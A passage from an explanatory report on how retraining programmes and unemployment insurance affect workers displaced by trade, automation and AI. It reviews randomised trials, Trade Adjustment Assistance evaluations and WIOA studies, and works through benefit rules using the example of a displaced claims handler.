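- everything, including the chance of paid training

People who could get one-to-one help from staff earned about $7,100 more over 30 months than people limited to basic services, a gain of 20 percent, according to follow-up surveys. Government earnings records show a smaller gain of $3,300, or 7 percent, over 36 months. The lower figure seems more reliable because the records cover everyone in the trial, while the surveys depend on people's memories and willingness to reply. However, the records miss self-employment and informal jobs. Either gain is surprisingly large for an average of 27 extra minutes of help per person. People who could get the help also had higher employment rates and hourly pay, and their jobs more often came with health insurance and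 paid holidays.

Offering paid training on top of staff help produced no further gain. In the surveys, people with the full offer earned about $3,400 more than the basic group but $3,700 less than people who had staff help alone, though the $3,700 difference could be due to chance. People with the full offer gave up earnings while they studied and had not made up the loss by the end of the follow-up.

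This is weak evidence about training itself, because the lottery barely changed who trained. Within 30 months, 50 percent of the people with the full offer had enrolled in a course, compared with 41 percent of those with staff help only and 34 percent of the basic group, who paid for it themselves or found other funding. Even if a course raised a trainee's earnings by 30 percent, the 9-point difference between the first two groups would raise average earnings in the full-offer group by less than 3 percent. Mathematica calls the result inconclusive but thinks later gains are unlikely, since most trainees had finished by about the eighth month.

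There are also signs that the courses were a poor fit. Only 41 percent of people with the full offer who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it. Some of the others found no work, and those who took jobs in other fields may have gained another skill that their employer did not need. About one in five dropped out of a course. Funding for the programmes in 2012 was the lowest in more than a decade, and many areas ran out of money for training.

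### Training for one industry

Community organisations have run a different kind of programme since the late 1980s. They choose an industry with well-paid vacancies, such as computing or health care, and ask its employers what they need. They select applicants, train them in an occupation and in the habits employers expect, and help them find and keep a job.

*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) brings together four randomised trials of sectoral employment programmes, with 6,465 participants. WorkAdvance tried one model with four American providers, including Per Scholas, a computing school in New York. Year Up gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes and a six-month internship. Project QUEST in San Antonio supports people, mostly Hispanic women, through one to three years of college courses for health care jobs. The Sectoral Employment Impact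 Study tested three established programmes, including an earlier version of Per Scholas. The figures below are the effects on average earnings of being offered a place.

| Trial | Year 2 | Latest year measured |
|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance | +14% | +12% (year 6) |
| Year Up | +39% | +34% (year 5) |
| Project QUEST | slightly negative | +15% (year 11) |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | +29% | none after year 2 |

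These gains are among the largest found in American training trials, and unlike the JTPA gains, they have not faded. Project QUEST's participants were still studying in the second year, and their gains became significant only in the fourth, so the programme would have looked like a failure after 30 months.

The offer also increased how much people trained, which the WIA offer hardly did. At the WorkAdvance providers, it raised the share of people who got any education or training by 21 to 27 percentage points. At Per Scholas, the share with a relevant credential rose from 8 to 54 percent. The trials of industry-specific programmes therefore tested training much better than the WIA trial did, which explains some of the difference in results.

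Results varied by provider. In the second and third years after the lottery, Per Scholas raised earnings by 31 percent, while St. Nick's Alliance, a New York provider that prepared people for jobs in pest control and hazardous material removal, had no effect on earnings. St. Nick's did get more people into those jobs, but those industries paid about as much as the ones they would have worked in anyway.

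Later trials also had mixed results. A manufacturing programme in Illinois raised earnings by 28 percent in the second year. Three health care programmes with courses of six to eight months produced no detectable gain within three years. Katz and colleagues note that these three barely increased the amount of training people received and seem to have targeted lower-paid occupations than Project QUEST did.

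Katz and colleagues also ask why employers don't provide this training themselves. A firm that teaches someone network administration may lose her to a competitor, so it spends less on training than the skill is worth to the whole industry. An outside organisation doesn't have to worry about that. This explanation fits lasting gains, because trainees keep a skill that many firms want. If the gains had come only from a temporary shortage of workers, newcomers would have competed them away.

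Another possibility is that selection and help with placement, rather than teaching, produce most of the earnings gains. Two WorkAdvance providers began by placing about half of their participants in jobs before training them, then switched to training nearly everyone first. Earnings gains were larger after the switch, but the difference could be due to chance or to the providers' growing experience.

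### More work or better-paid work

Higher average earnings could mean that more people have jobs or that people have better jobs. If training only added jobs of the kind participants already had, it would help the unemployed but not people who have a job and need a better one.

In the second and third years of WorkAdvance, people with the offer earned 13 percent more than the control group, and they had paid work in 5 percent more quarters. In logs, as with the earnings of displaced workers:

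ln(1.134) = ln(1.049) + ln(1.081)

0.126 = 0.048 + 0.078

More frequent work accounts for 38 percent of the gain, and higher earnings in each quarter worked account for 62 percent. The records don't include hours, so the higher quarterly earnings could come from longer weeks or higher hourly pay.

Surveys of participants suggest that much of the earnings gain comes from higher hourly pay. Two years after the WorkAdvance lottery, 26 percent of people offered a place had a job paying more than $15 an hour, compared with 21 percent of the control group. For Year Up, 46 percent of those offered a place had a job paying at least $15 an hour after 18 months, compared with 15 percent of the control group. Year Up and Project QUEST also raised full-time employment for a time, which reduces hours-based underemployment.

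Better jobs account for more of the earnings gains as time passes. Year Up's effect on employment faded in the third year, and WorkAdvance's had disappeared by the fifth and sixth years, but participants in both programmes continued to earn more than the control groups.

Participants also moved into better-paid kinds of work. Katz and colleagues found that the WorkAdvance offer raised the average American earnings in each person's occupation by about $4,800, or 19 percent. For Per Scholas the rise was about $12,600. This is the reverse of occupational downgrading, and the best evidence from the trials that training can remedy underemployment as well as unemployment. Participants still earned less than the average for their new occupations, perhaps because they were beginners.

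### Two hundred other evaluations

American trials are a small part of the evidence. Card, Kluve and Weber (2015), in *What Works?*, collected 857 estimates from 207 evaluations of programmes for job seekers around the world, most of them not randomised. Germany supplied 253 of the estimates and the US 57. For the studies that measured employment, the average effects in percentage points were:

| | Within a year of finishing | One to two years | More than two years |
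|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Help with job search | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Subsidised private-sector jobs | 1.1 | 6.2 | 21.1 |
| Randomised studies of all types | 4.4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Other studies of all types | 0.9 | 6.0 | 11.0 |

Training is slow to get people into work because those on a course often stop applying for jobs, which economists call the lock-in effect. Help with job search gets people into work quickly but teaches them little, so its effect does not grow.

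Some of the growth over time comes from comparing different studies. When Card and colleagues tracked the same programme and participants, the effect of training still rose by about 3 points between the first period and the second. The effect of subsidised private-sector jobs did not rise, so the figure of 21.1 for those jobs probably reflects which programmes researchers followed for longest.

The effects found in randomised studies shrink over time, while those found in other studies grow. Card and colleagues warn against reading much into this contrast, because many of the randomised studies tested help with job search and many of the others tested training. After they adjusted for such differences, randomised estimates were about 1 point lower than the rest, which is within the margin of error. But only 13 percent of the training estimates, and none of the German ones, came from randomised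 trials. The evidence that ordinary training helps after two years therefore comes mostly from non-randomised studies, in which a rebound in earnings could have been mistaken for an effect of the course.

Unemployment insurance recipients, who are probably the most similar to displaced workers, gained nothing in the first year, about 4 points in the second and 8.5 points later. The review also finds smaller effects for older participants than for mixed-age groups, but it counts everyone aged 25 or over as older, so it cannot show how training affects 55-year-olds.

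The larger gap in the evidence on underemployment is that 57 percent of the estimates measure only whether people have jobs, and 21 percent measure earnings. The industry-specific trials are more informative about underemployment because they recorded pay and occupation.

### Would it work for displaced office workers?

Most participants in the industry-specific trials were poor and did not have degrees, and more than three quarters were Black or Hispanic. Most were out of work when they joined, except in Project QUEST. Providers tested applicants' reading and mathematics and required them to attend interviews and sessions before admitting them, which put off the less motivated. This screening does not bias the results, because the lottery came after it. But the results apply to people who would pass the screening, and nobody knows how well the programmes would work if they admitted everyone.

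A displaced claims handler would easily pass the screening for these programmes, but she starts from a higher wage than the trial participants and has lost more. Her hotel job pays $39,520 a year, and her old job paid $66,560. If training raised her pay by 12 percent, as WorkAdvance did, she would recover about a sixth of the difference. A 34 percent increase, as in Year Up, would recover about half.

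She would also lose far more income by studying than someone who earned $15,000 before the course. Two years of full-time study would cost her about $79,000 in hotel wages. If she then earned 15 percent more than the hotel pays, matching the gain of Project QUEST's participants over their control group, she would need about 13 years to make up the loss, not counting tuition. A mid-career worker would probably do better to take a short course during a spell of unemployment than to leave a job for a long one, unless the new occupation pays much more. This estimate assumes that better-paid workers would gain the same percentage as low-paid ones, which the trials did not test.

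Training many more people could also reduce the gain for each. If a trainee gets a job that someone else would have had, a trial comparing trainees with a control group measures her gain but not the other person's loss. A French experiment described by Katz and colleagues varied how many young job seekers in each area got help with their search. It found such losses where unemployment was high but not where it was low. Industry-specific programmes reduce the risk by aiming at growing occupations. But if AI displaced thousands of office workers in one city, they would compete for the same vacancies when unemployment was high. Jacobs argues that the programmes may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them.

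Cost is another obstacle to expansion. The federal programmes for adults and dislocated workers received about $2 billion in the year to June 2016 and served 6.6 million people, roughly $300 each, though most used only basic services. Per Scholas cost about $4,500 more per person than the services its control group used, and raised earnings by nearly $29,000 per person over five years. Year Up's net cost was about $23,000 per person, and its benefits to society over five years were about 1.7 times that. Putting a million displaced workers through Year Up would cost about $23 billion.

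The most serious doubt is whether the same jobs will still be available to trainees. The gains came from entry-level work before generative AI, and the programmes with the largest gains prepared people for office and computing jobs. Per Scholas's trainees most often became computer support specialists and network administrators, and Year Up concentrates on computing, business and finance. Another successful programme, in Boston, trained people for clerical and medical office work. Medical secretaries now have one of the highest AI exposure scores and little capacity to adapt. American firms have hired fewer young people into exposed occupations since 2022, and a 45-year-old who has just finished a computing course would apply for some of the same junior posts.

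Project QUEST's courses in nursing and other health care work look safer from AI because patients need care in person, but they take the longest. Programmes can also change what they teach. Per Scholas moved from teaching computer repair in the early 2000s to teaching a wider range of computing skills in the 2010s, and it raised earnings in both periods. That worked because employers still wanted beginners, and changing the courses cannot make up for a shortage of junior jobs.

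Brookings describes many election-year proposals on AI and work, including a "right to retraining" in some states. Molly Kinder of Brookings, quoted in a Miami Herald opinion piece, calls retraining "one of the worst-performing categories of labor market intervention". Her description fits the JTPA and WIA results better than those of Year Up or Per Scholas. A right to retraining that only paid for courses would resemble the WIA offer, which mostly went to people who could have trained without it or did not train at all. The programmes that raised pay had staff who knew which local employers were hiring, and a state would have to fund such staff as well as the courses.

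## Retraining programmes studied through earnings records

Researchers running a randomised trial of retraining have to hold a lottery before anyone enrols and then wait years for the results. Government earnings records let them study far larger numbers of people who trained long ago, many of whom had lost jobs to imports or machines. But no lottery decided who trained, so researchers have to construct a comparison group. Their estimates for the same programme can differ by tens of thousands of dollars per person depending on how they construct it.

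### Matching trainees with similar people

Researchers usually estimate the effect of training by matching. For each trainee, they look for someone who did not train but resembles her in everything the records contain, such as age, schooling, old occupation, region and past pay. The estimate is the average difference in later pay between the trainees and their matches.

Few people are alike in every characteristic, so researchers often estimate each person's chance of enrolling from those characteristics, then match people who enrolled with people who didn't but had about the same chance. A 50-year-old clerk who enrolled might be matched with a 35-year-old machinist who didn't because both had a 12 percent chance. Over thousands of such pairs, though, the two groups have about the same mix of ages, occupations and past pay.

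Matching on past pay reduces the bias from earnings rebounding after a bad year, because the comparison workers had similarly bad years. It cannot correct for differences that the records leave out. For example, 30 in every 100 trainees might know an employer who would pay them $10,000 a year more with or without a certificate, compared with only 10 in every 100 of their matches. The trainees would then earn $2,000 a year more on average, even if the course taught them nothing.

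### Lenient and strict officers

In some programmes an official decides who gets help, and some officials approve more people than others. If workers reach a lenient or a strict officer by chance, the choice of officer works like a lottery:

effect of approval = (average later earnings with the lenient officer − average with the strict officer) ÷ (approval rate of the lenient officer − approval rate of the strict officer)

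Suppose two officers each handle 1,000 similar workers. One approves 80 percent for training and the other 50 percent, and their workers later earn an average of $21,500 and $20,000 a year, respectively. Approval then raises earnings by $1,500 ÷ 0.3, or $5,000 a year. Researchers use the same division to estimate the effect of training from the effect of being offered it.

The $5,000 applies only to the 30 workers in every 100 whose approval depended on the officer. The method also fails if managers assign certain kinds of cases to certain officers, or if officers affect workers' earnings other than by approving them.

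### Two verdicts on Trade Adjustment Assistance

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. It paid for up to two years of training, or three for some people, and extended unemployment benefits for those who stayed enrolled. Between 2001 and 2016 the median cost per participant was about $7,500 a year for training and $15,000 a year for benefits.

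Mathematica, which also ran the WIA trial, evaluated the Trade Adjustment Assistance programme for the Labor Department in 2012 by matching participants with people who claimed only ordinary unemployment benefits. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that after four years participants had almost caught up with their matches in employment and earnings and were slightly ahead on some measures. They had not made up the earnings they lost while training, even counting the payments they received. Mathematica put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant.

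Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reached a much more favourable conclusion by comparing workers whose cases went to more and less lenient investigators. A Labor Department investigator decided whether imports or offshoring had caused a plant's layoffs, and approval covered everyone the plant laid off within a three-year window. The department assigned cases mainly by workload. Because some investigators specialised in certain industries, Hyman compared cases within the same industry and adjusted for each investigator's experience. Being assigned an investigator whose approval rate was 10 percentage points higher raised a worker's chance of approval by about 6 points. Hyman followed about 300,000 displaced workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia, using earnings records from 1990 to 2011.

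Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained. After ten years, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who were not approved.

Hyman estimates that two thirds of the gain came from working more often. Approved workers had earnings in 0.64 more quarters a year, which at about $5,900 a quarter comes to roughly $34,000 over nine years. Hyman attributes the other third to higher wages, but the records don't include hours, so longer hours could explain some of that third.

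This split depends on which total is used. Hyman estimates an average gain of $10,256 a year after training, which would add up to about $92,000 over the same nine years. The $50,000 is probably lower because it counts years after the data end as years of zero earnings. More frequent work would explain only 37 percent of the $92,000, and better-paid or longer work would explain the rest. TAA therefore reduced joblessness, but it is uncertain how much it helped people into better jobs.

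### Why the verdicts differ

Mathematica followed people for four years and Hyman for ten, but this explains less of the difference between their results than it might seem. Hyman estimates that the yearly gain is large soon after training and then shrinks, so a four-year study should have included some of the years with the largest gains.

Timing in the business cycle probably matters more. Mathematica studied people who lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. Many trainees finished their courses during the Great Recession, while matched workers who did not join TAA could look for work straight away in a fairly healthy economy. Hyman's data cover two decades of good and bad years. People who signed up for TAA may also have expected more trouble finding work than people with the same age and past pay who did not, which could have affected Mathematica's result.

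Hyman's estimate looks too large. It measures the effect of approval, and Mathematica estimated that only 25 to 45 percent of eligible workers took up the programme. If approval helped only those who took it up, they gained an average of between $111,000 and $200,000 over ten years, though they had earned only about $27,000 a year before their layoffs. Either far more people took part at the plants in Hyman's sample, or the true gain was smaller. Hyman also notes that the estimate applies to borderline cases, which may not be the workers trade hurt most.

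The estimated value of TAA is positive in one study and negative in the other, and the true value may well lie between them. Hyman's method is better at removing hidden differences between the people compared, but even his estimate of the return to society is only 0 to 9 percent a year, depending on how much the taxes that fund the programme harm the economy.

### How the gains faded

The yearly earnings gain had disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman attributes this to the courses, most of which were short and vocational and taught skills that employers soon stopped wanting. Between 2001 and 2007, the jobs trainees most often aimed for included computer operator, office clerk, transcribing-machine operator, medical assistant and nursing aide. Software has since taken over much of the work in the first three.

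The untrained workers may also have caught up, in which case the trainees' skills need not have lost value. But in states where people trained for longer than the median, the gain did not fade. Those states may differ in other ways, such as how well they fund their colleges, but the pattern fits the lasting gains from Project QUEST's long courses.

In counties with high unemployment, TAA approval also made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

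### What remains of the programme

TAA lapsed in 2022 when Congress did not renew it. According to Equitable Growth, as of March 2026 it served only workers the Labor Department had already approved, and the Trump administration had proposed ending it.

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reached few of the people it was meant for when Chinese imports surged in the early to mid-2000s. The imports may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs, but from 2004 to 2006 TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Workers often waited months or years for help because an official first had to establish why they had lost their jobs. A claims handler replaced by software would not have qualified. A similar programme for AI would have to separate layoffs due to AI from those due to weak sales or high interest rates, which economists struggle to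 do even with national data.

### Evidence from Denmark

*What Works for the Unemployed?* (2023), by Anders Humlum, Jakob Munch and Mette Rasmussen, applies the same method to ordinary unemployed people in Denmark. Caseworkers there differ in how often they send similar people on courses, and people are assigned to them largely by chance. The study found that being sent on classroom training raised employment by 25 percent two years after the job loss. A conventional comparison missed this gain because the people who trained already had worse prospects, in ways the records did not show. The same bias would have made TAA look worse in Mathematica's evaluation.

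The Danish gains came from people who finished their courses, and the courses helped them change occupation. Workers whose jobs were exposed to offshoring usually lost more when they became unemployed, and they also gained more from training.

Longer courses can have larger effects. In *Changing Tracks* (2023), Humlum, Munch and Pernille Plato studied Danes who were injured at work and could no longer do physical jobs. Access to degree programmes depended partly on earlier vocational training, so the researchers could compare injured workers with and without access. The degrees moved people from disability benefits into full-time work, and those who retrained earned 25 percent more than before the injury. The savings on benefits and the extra taxes came to about four times the cost of the subsidies.

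These workers moved from manual jobs into office and professional ones, often using what they knew from their old trade. A displaced claims handler would be starting from office work, and AI is now reducing demand for some of it.

### Which subjects paid

In the US, many displaced workers retrain by taking ordinary classes at a community college, a public college that offers courses of up to two years. *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) linked college transcripts to earnings records for people in Washington State who lost their jobs in the early 1990s.

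The equivalent of one academic year of classes raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. A year of mathematics, science or technical vocational courses, which included health care and skilled trades, raised earnings by about 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women. Less technical courses raised earnings little, if at all.

If retraining raised the claims handler's hotel pay by 29 percent, she would earn about $11,500 more a year. A year of full-time study would cost her $39,520 in wages, which she would recover in about three and a half years, not counting tuition. With a 13 percent gain, it would take nearly eight years. She would also have to choose a subject that raises pay now, because some of the technical courses of the early 1990s trained people for computing work that AI can now do.

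The comparison is between displaced workers who took these courses and those who did not, so differences among the students may explain some of the earnings gap between fields of study. People who choose chemistry over a general business course may already be better at mathematics, and employers might have paid them more anyway.

### Workers leaving AI-exposed occupations

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) replaced the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) in 2014 and now provides most federal funding for job-search help and training. About 500,000 people a year take part in its programmes for adults and dislocated workers, and about 200,000 of them get training vouchers. The vouchers cost about $500 million a year, or $2,500 each.

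Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, compared WIOA trainees with similar people who got only help with their job search. Their revised paper covers 1.9 million training spells between 2012 and 2024. For people from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised pay by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. (Another revision gives $900 and $2,900.) Hyman and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to more courses in skills that complement AI. Gains for people from less exposed occupations were high throughout.

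The first version, from August 2025, emphasised a different result. Hyman and colleagues estimated that workers from exposed occupations gained an average of $1,470 a quarter, or about 14 percent of their pay. People who trained for an AI-intensive job gained only $1,039, which is 29 percent less. The comparison was rough, because the $1,470 average also included workers aiming for AI-intensive jobs.

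The summary of the revised paper drops the 29 percent figure and instead reports how the gains grew over time. The first version attributed that growth to the tight labour market after the pandemic, when firms had to hire people they would normally have passed over, whereas the revised version attributes it to workers moving into less exposed work. In both versions, workers from exposed occupations did best when they moved away from AI-exposed jobs. However, the first version also found that most trainees went into jobs at least as exposed as their old ones, so this route may have been open only to a minority.

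The reliability of the estimated gains depends on the matching. In the first version, the researchers matched people exactly on the year they left the programme, the broad type of their old job and its level of AI exposure, and approximately on age, sex, schooling, location and other characteristics. They did not match on past pay, but the two groups had earned about the same beforehand, which is reassuring. Caseworkers decide who may train, and Hyman and colleagues argue that this makes enrolment partly a matter of chance. But caseworkers could also make enrolment less random by picking people they expect to succeed. The records do not identify the caseworker, so the researchers could not compare lenient caseworkers with strict ones.

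The latest gains are also surprisingly large. Trainees from exposed occupations had earned about $44,000 a year in the first version's data. If that is still roughly right, a gain of $3,000 a quarter is a rise of more than 25%, from courses that cost about $2,500. The first version followed people for only three quarters after the programme and included only those who were in work throughout, although adding the others hardly changed the result.

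Most of these trainees did not lose their jobs to generative AI, and much of the data predates ChatGPT. Those from AI-exposed occupations had most often worked in customer service, as cashiers or as office clerks. Karen Ni, one of the researchers, says in Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* that the results apply to mostly lower-income displaced workers and do not mean everyone should train.

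### Did training lead away from automatable work?

Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, used the same WIOA records and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They examined 23 million spells in the programme, mostly between 2017 and 2023, but only 1.08 million of these included formal training. They scored the change in each person's work from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no change. Half the score depends on the change in pay, a quarter on whether the new job involves fewer routine mental tasks, and a quarter on whether it involves fewer routine manual tasks.

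The typical score was close to zero. Among people whose records were complete enough, 27 percent returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. About 76 percent of trainees earned more afterwards, but many had been earning very little. Trainees' past pay was about half that of other participants. Jacobs and Canedy think much of the rise in earnings may be the usual rebound after a bad period.

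The researchers conclude that training rarely moved people into less automatable work, which slightly understates their results. Among trainees, 39 percent moved to jobs with fewer routine mental tasks and 29 percent to jobs with fewer routine manual tasks, compared with about 22 percent of people who did not train. Truck driving was the most common job after training, at 16 percent, and nursing jobs were also common. Trainees came from different jobs than people who did not train, so training may not have caused the difference.

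The two studies overlap less than their shared data suggest:

| | Hyman and colleagues (first version) | Jacobs and Canedy |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did trainees earn more than similar people who got only job-search help? | Did participants end up in better-paid and less routine work? |
| Measure of technology | AI exposure of the occupation | Routine tasks in the occupation |
| Follow-up | Three quarters | Four quarters |
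| Matched pairs | 108,215 | 64,527 |
| Matched effect of training | +$1,470 a quarter for workers from exposed occupations | −0.009 on the scale from −1 to 1 |

The studies appear to conflict partly because they measure different things. A cashier who trains as a paralegal leaves routine work, but moves into a job where AI can do many of the tasks. She would score well on Jacobs and Canedy's measure, a limit they acknowledge. Their study describes how the US handled earlier automation, while Hyman and colleagues study AI. Jacobs and Canedy's broadest finding is also about the whole programme, which trains about one participant in twenty, so it can be true even if training works.

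The results in the last row are harder to reconcile. Both teams compared trainees with similar people who did not train, so the rebound should not explain either result. If trainees gained 14 percent in pay, that should have raised their scores. A move into more routine jobs could have cancelled the gain, but Jacobs and Canedy report only the combined score for the matched pairs. Their matches were also weaker. Few people who had not trained resembled the trainees, so Jacobs and Canedy reused many comparison workers, and they treat the result as suggestive. Hyman and colleagues have better evidence on pay, though their estimate is probably too optimistic.

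Jacobs and Canedy's figures suggest another reason for the growing gains in the revised paper by Hyman and colleagues. The share of all participants whose scores improved fell from 65 percent in 2020 to 48 percent in 2023, and the average improvement in pay fell almost to zero. If people who got only job-search help were doing worse, training would appear more valuable even if trainees did no better than before.

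Both studies depend on the small share of records that show a person's occupation before and after the programme. Jacobs and Canedy had both occupations for 1.2 percent of records, and they suspect that the local offices with good records also run better programmes. Including only people with earnings after the programme also leaves out those who never found work, who are probably the ones it helped least.

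Apprenticeships, in which an employer trains people as they work, did better. Among 1,483 matched pairs, apprentices scored 0.038 higher than similar participants. But they were 28 years old on average, and more of them already had jobs when they joined. Apprentices have also, by definition, found an employer willing to hire them, which is the hardest step for many displaced workers.

Older people and those who had lost stable jobs did worse. Scores improved for 65 percent of people in their early twenties and 47 percent of those in their early sixties. They improved for 66 percent of people in the stream for low-income adults and 49 percent of those in the stream for dislocated workers, where the claims handler would enrol. People in that stream had usually earned more before, so a course that led to an ordinary entry-level job would raise the pay of someone who had been working in a kitchen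 but still leave her far below $32 an hour.

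## Unemployment benefits and short-time work

In the US, displaced workers who are training or looking for work get their income mainly from unemployment insurance, which the states run under federal rules and fund by taxing employers' payrolls. The size and length of the benefit largely determine how soon they have to take whatever job they can get.

### Who qualifies, and for how much

To qualify, a worker generally has to have lost her job through no fault of her own and to have earned enough in a "base period" of about a year before the claim. She then has to be available for work and look for it every week. People who quit usually get nothing. The states set the details, which differ widely. In 2023, the minimum base-period earnings were $130 in Hawaii and $8,103 in Arizona (Cramer and Nunn 2026, *Understanding Eligibility and Take-Up in State Unemployment Insurance Programs*).

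Benefits typically replace 35 to 55 percent of lost wages, but each state caps the weekly amount. In early 2026 the caps ranged from $235 in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington State, according to *UI benefits have not kept up with the rise in unemployment* (2026) by NELP, a workers' advocacy group. The claims handler would get $640 a week for up to 26 weeks in Washington, or $16,640 in all. In Florida, where the cap is $275 and benefits last 12 weeks while unemployment is low, she would get $3,300, which is less than three weeks of her old pay.

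She may also have to accept a lesser job to keep her benefit. Claimants can lose their benefit by refusing "suitable" work, and in some states the definition widens with time. After ten weeks, North Carolina can treat any job as suitable if it pays 120 percent of the claimant's weekly benefit. Even for someone on the state's maximum benefit, that is well below the $760 a week the hotel pays.

Germany's unemployment insurance is more generous. Anyone with at least 12 months of insured work in the previous 30 months can claim 60 percent of previous take-home pay, or 67 percent with children. With two years of contributions the benefit lasts 12 months, and a 58-year-old with a long enough record can draw it for 24 months. Means-tested support is available after that.

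### Who falls outside

In February 2026 about 1.85 million Americans were drawing state benefits and 7.57 million were unemployed, or about one recipient for every four unemployed people. Cramer and Nunn estimate that 46 percent of unemployed Americans were eligible for benefits in 2024, about five points fewer than in 2000. Roughly half of the fall came from states cutting the maximum number of weeks of benefits. Most of the rest came from changes in who is unemployed, mainly an increase in people out of work for longer than benefits last. The estimate does not account for the earnings test, so the true share is probably lower.

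Nearly three quarters of unemployed Americans did not apply for unemployment benefits in 2022, according to Fortune. In surveys from 2018 and 2022, nearly two thirds of recent workers who had not applied thought they were ineligible, and many were probably right. Among the others, a quarter expected to be back at work soon, a fifth had a negative view of the programme or thought they did not need it, and 9 percent did not know about it or had trouble filing. When the economist Ayushi Narayan contacted all 50 state agencies, some had nobody available to answer.

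The self-employed, about 16.5 million Americans in 2025, are usually not covered because no employer pays the tax for them, though Congress covered them temporarily during the pandemic. New entrants cannot claim either, because they lack the recent earnings needed to qualify. This is a serious gap because AI's clearest effect so far is on young people whom firms never hire. A graduate who spends a year applying for claims-processing jobs that no longer exist gets no unemployment insurance, because they have not lost a job.

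Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats proposed a bill in October 2026 that would create a "jobseeker's allowance" for people outside the unemployment insurance system, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) instead proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to give workers a reason to join. In Denmark, funds with historic ties to unions already run unemployment insurance, and new graduates can claim a reduced benefit without having worked.

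### Whether benefits lead to better jobs

Longer unemployment benefits can raise or lower the wage people get in their next job. They let people turn down poor offers, but they also lengthen the search, and meanwhile people's skills fade and employers become warier of hiring them.

Economists have used age limits in benefit rules to separate these effects. In Austria, workers who lost a job just after turning 40 could draw benefits for 39 weeks, while those just under 40 could draw them for 30. The two groups are otherwise nearly identical, so the limit assigns the longer benefits almost at random. Arash Nekoei and Andrea Weber found in 2017 that the extra nine weeks raised pay in the next job by about 0.5 percent and lengthened time out of work by only about two days.

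Other researchers found that longer benefits led to no better jobs, or to worse ones. In an earlier Austrian study, David Card, Raj Chetty and Weber found that extending benefits from 20 weeks to 30 lowered the rate at which people found jobs in the first 20 weeks by 5 to 9 percent, with little or no improvement in the jobs they got. Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender studied Germans in their forties who qualified for about six extra months of benefits. These workers stayed out of work longer and then earned about 0.8 percent less for each additional month without a job.

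Nekoei and Weber think the studies' results differ because the two forces vary in strength. Being choosier raises people's pay when an extension hardly lengthens unemployment, but when it lengthens unemployment a lot, the lost time lowers their pay by more than choosiness raises it. Either way, the effects on pay are small. For the claims handler, 0.5 percent of her old pay is about $6 a week, while the hotel job would pay her $520 less.

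American results look more favourable. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites research in which longer benefits improved job matches, particularly for women, non-white workers and people with less education. It also cites evidence that wages fell and job matches worsened in North Carolina after the state cut benefits in 2013. This may be because Americans have less to fall back on. In a Federal Reserve survey for 2025, 37 percent said they could not cover a $400 expense with cash or its equivalent, and people in that position may take the first job they are offered.

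Researchers also disagree about how much benefits discourage work. Equitable Growth points to California records from 2000 to 2020 that show little effect. But Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas found that when Missouri cut the maximum duration of benefits by 16 weeks in 2011, people who claimed just after the cut were out of work for about four weeks less than those who claimed just before it. The later claimants may have taken some jobs they would otherwise have refused.

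The evidence that unemployment benefits support household income is much stronger than the evidence that they lead to better jobs. Household spending drops sharply when benefits run out. These studies mostly cover people whose old kind of work still existed. When that work has disappeared permanently, benefits can raise later pay only if the worker uses the time to train or to look in another field.

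### Partial benefits for part-time work

Someone who loses a full-time job and finds a part-time one can often keep part of her benefit. Washington State's rule is:

benefit = full benefit − 0.75 × (weekly pay − $5)

For the claims handler, who has found 22 hours a week at $32, this gives:

640 − 0.75 × (704 − 5) = $116

She therefore has a total of $820 a week. Each extra dollar she earns reduces her benefit by 75 cents until her pay reaches about $858, when the benefit ends. Working 22 hours leaves her only $180 better off than not working, or about $8 an hour before tax and travel.

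The loss is smaller than it looks because Washington sets a total benefit for the year, in her case $16,640, and she can still claim what is left if the part-time job ends. She also has to keep looking for full-time work, which the Belgian research on lesser jobs suggests is worth doing. Many other states are harsher. They ignore a small amount of pay and then cut the benefit by a dollar for every dollar earned, so extra hours don't raise a worker's total income until the benefit reaches zero.

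Wyden's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would set national minimums. States would have to pay at least three quarters of previous earnings, up to a higher cap, and ignore part-time pay worth up to a third of the benefit. The claims handler's full benefit would rise to $960. This is her weekly income at different hours, if the state subtracts everything above the ignored third:

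| Hours at $32 | Pay | Total with benefit, Washington's rule | Total with benefit, under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $640 | $960 |
| 10 | $320 | $724 | $1,280 |
| 22 | $704 | $820 | $1,280 |
| 26 | $832 | $852 | $1,280 |
| 30 | $960 | $960 | $960 |

Under the bill, a worker with at least 10 but fewer than 30 hours would have exactly her old income, because the full benefit, three quarters of her old pay, plus a third of that benefit equals her old pay. At 30 hours her pay equals her full benefit, so she no longer qualifies and her income falls by $320.

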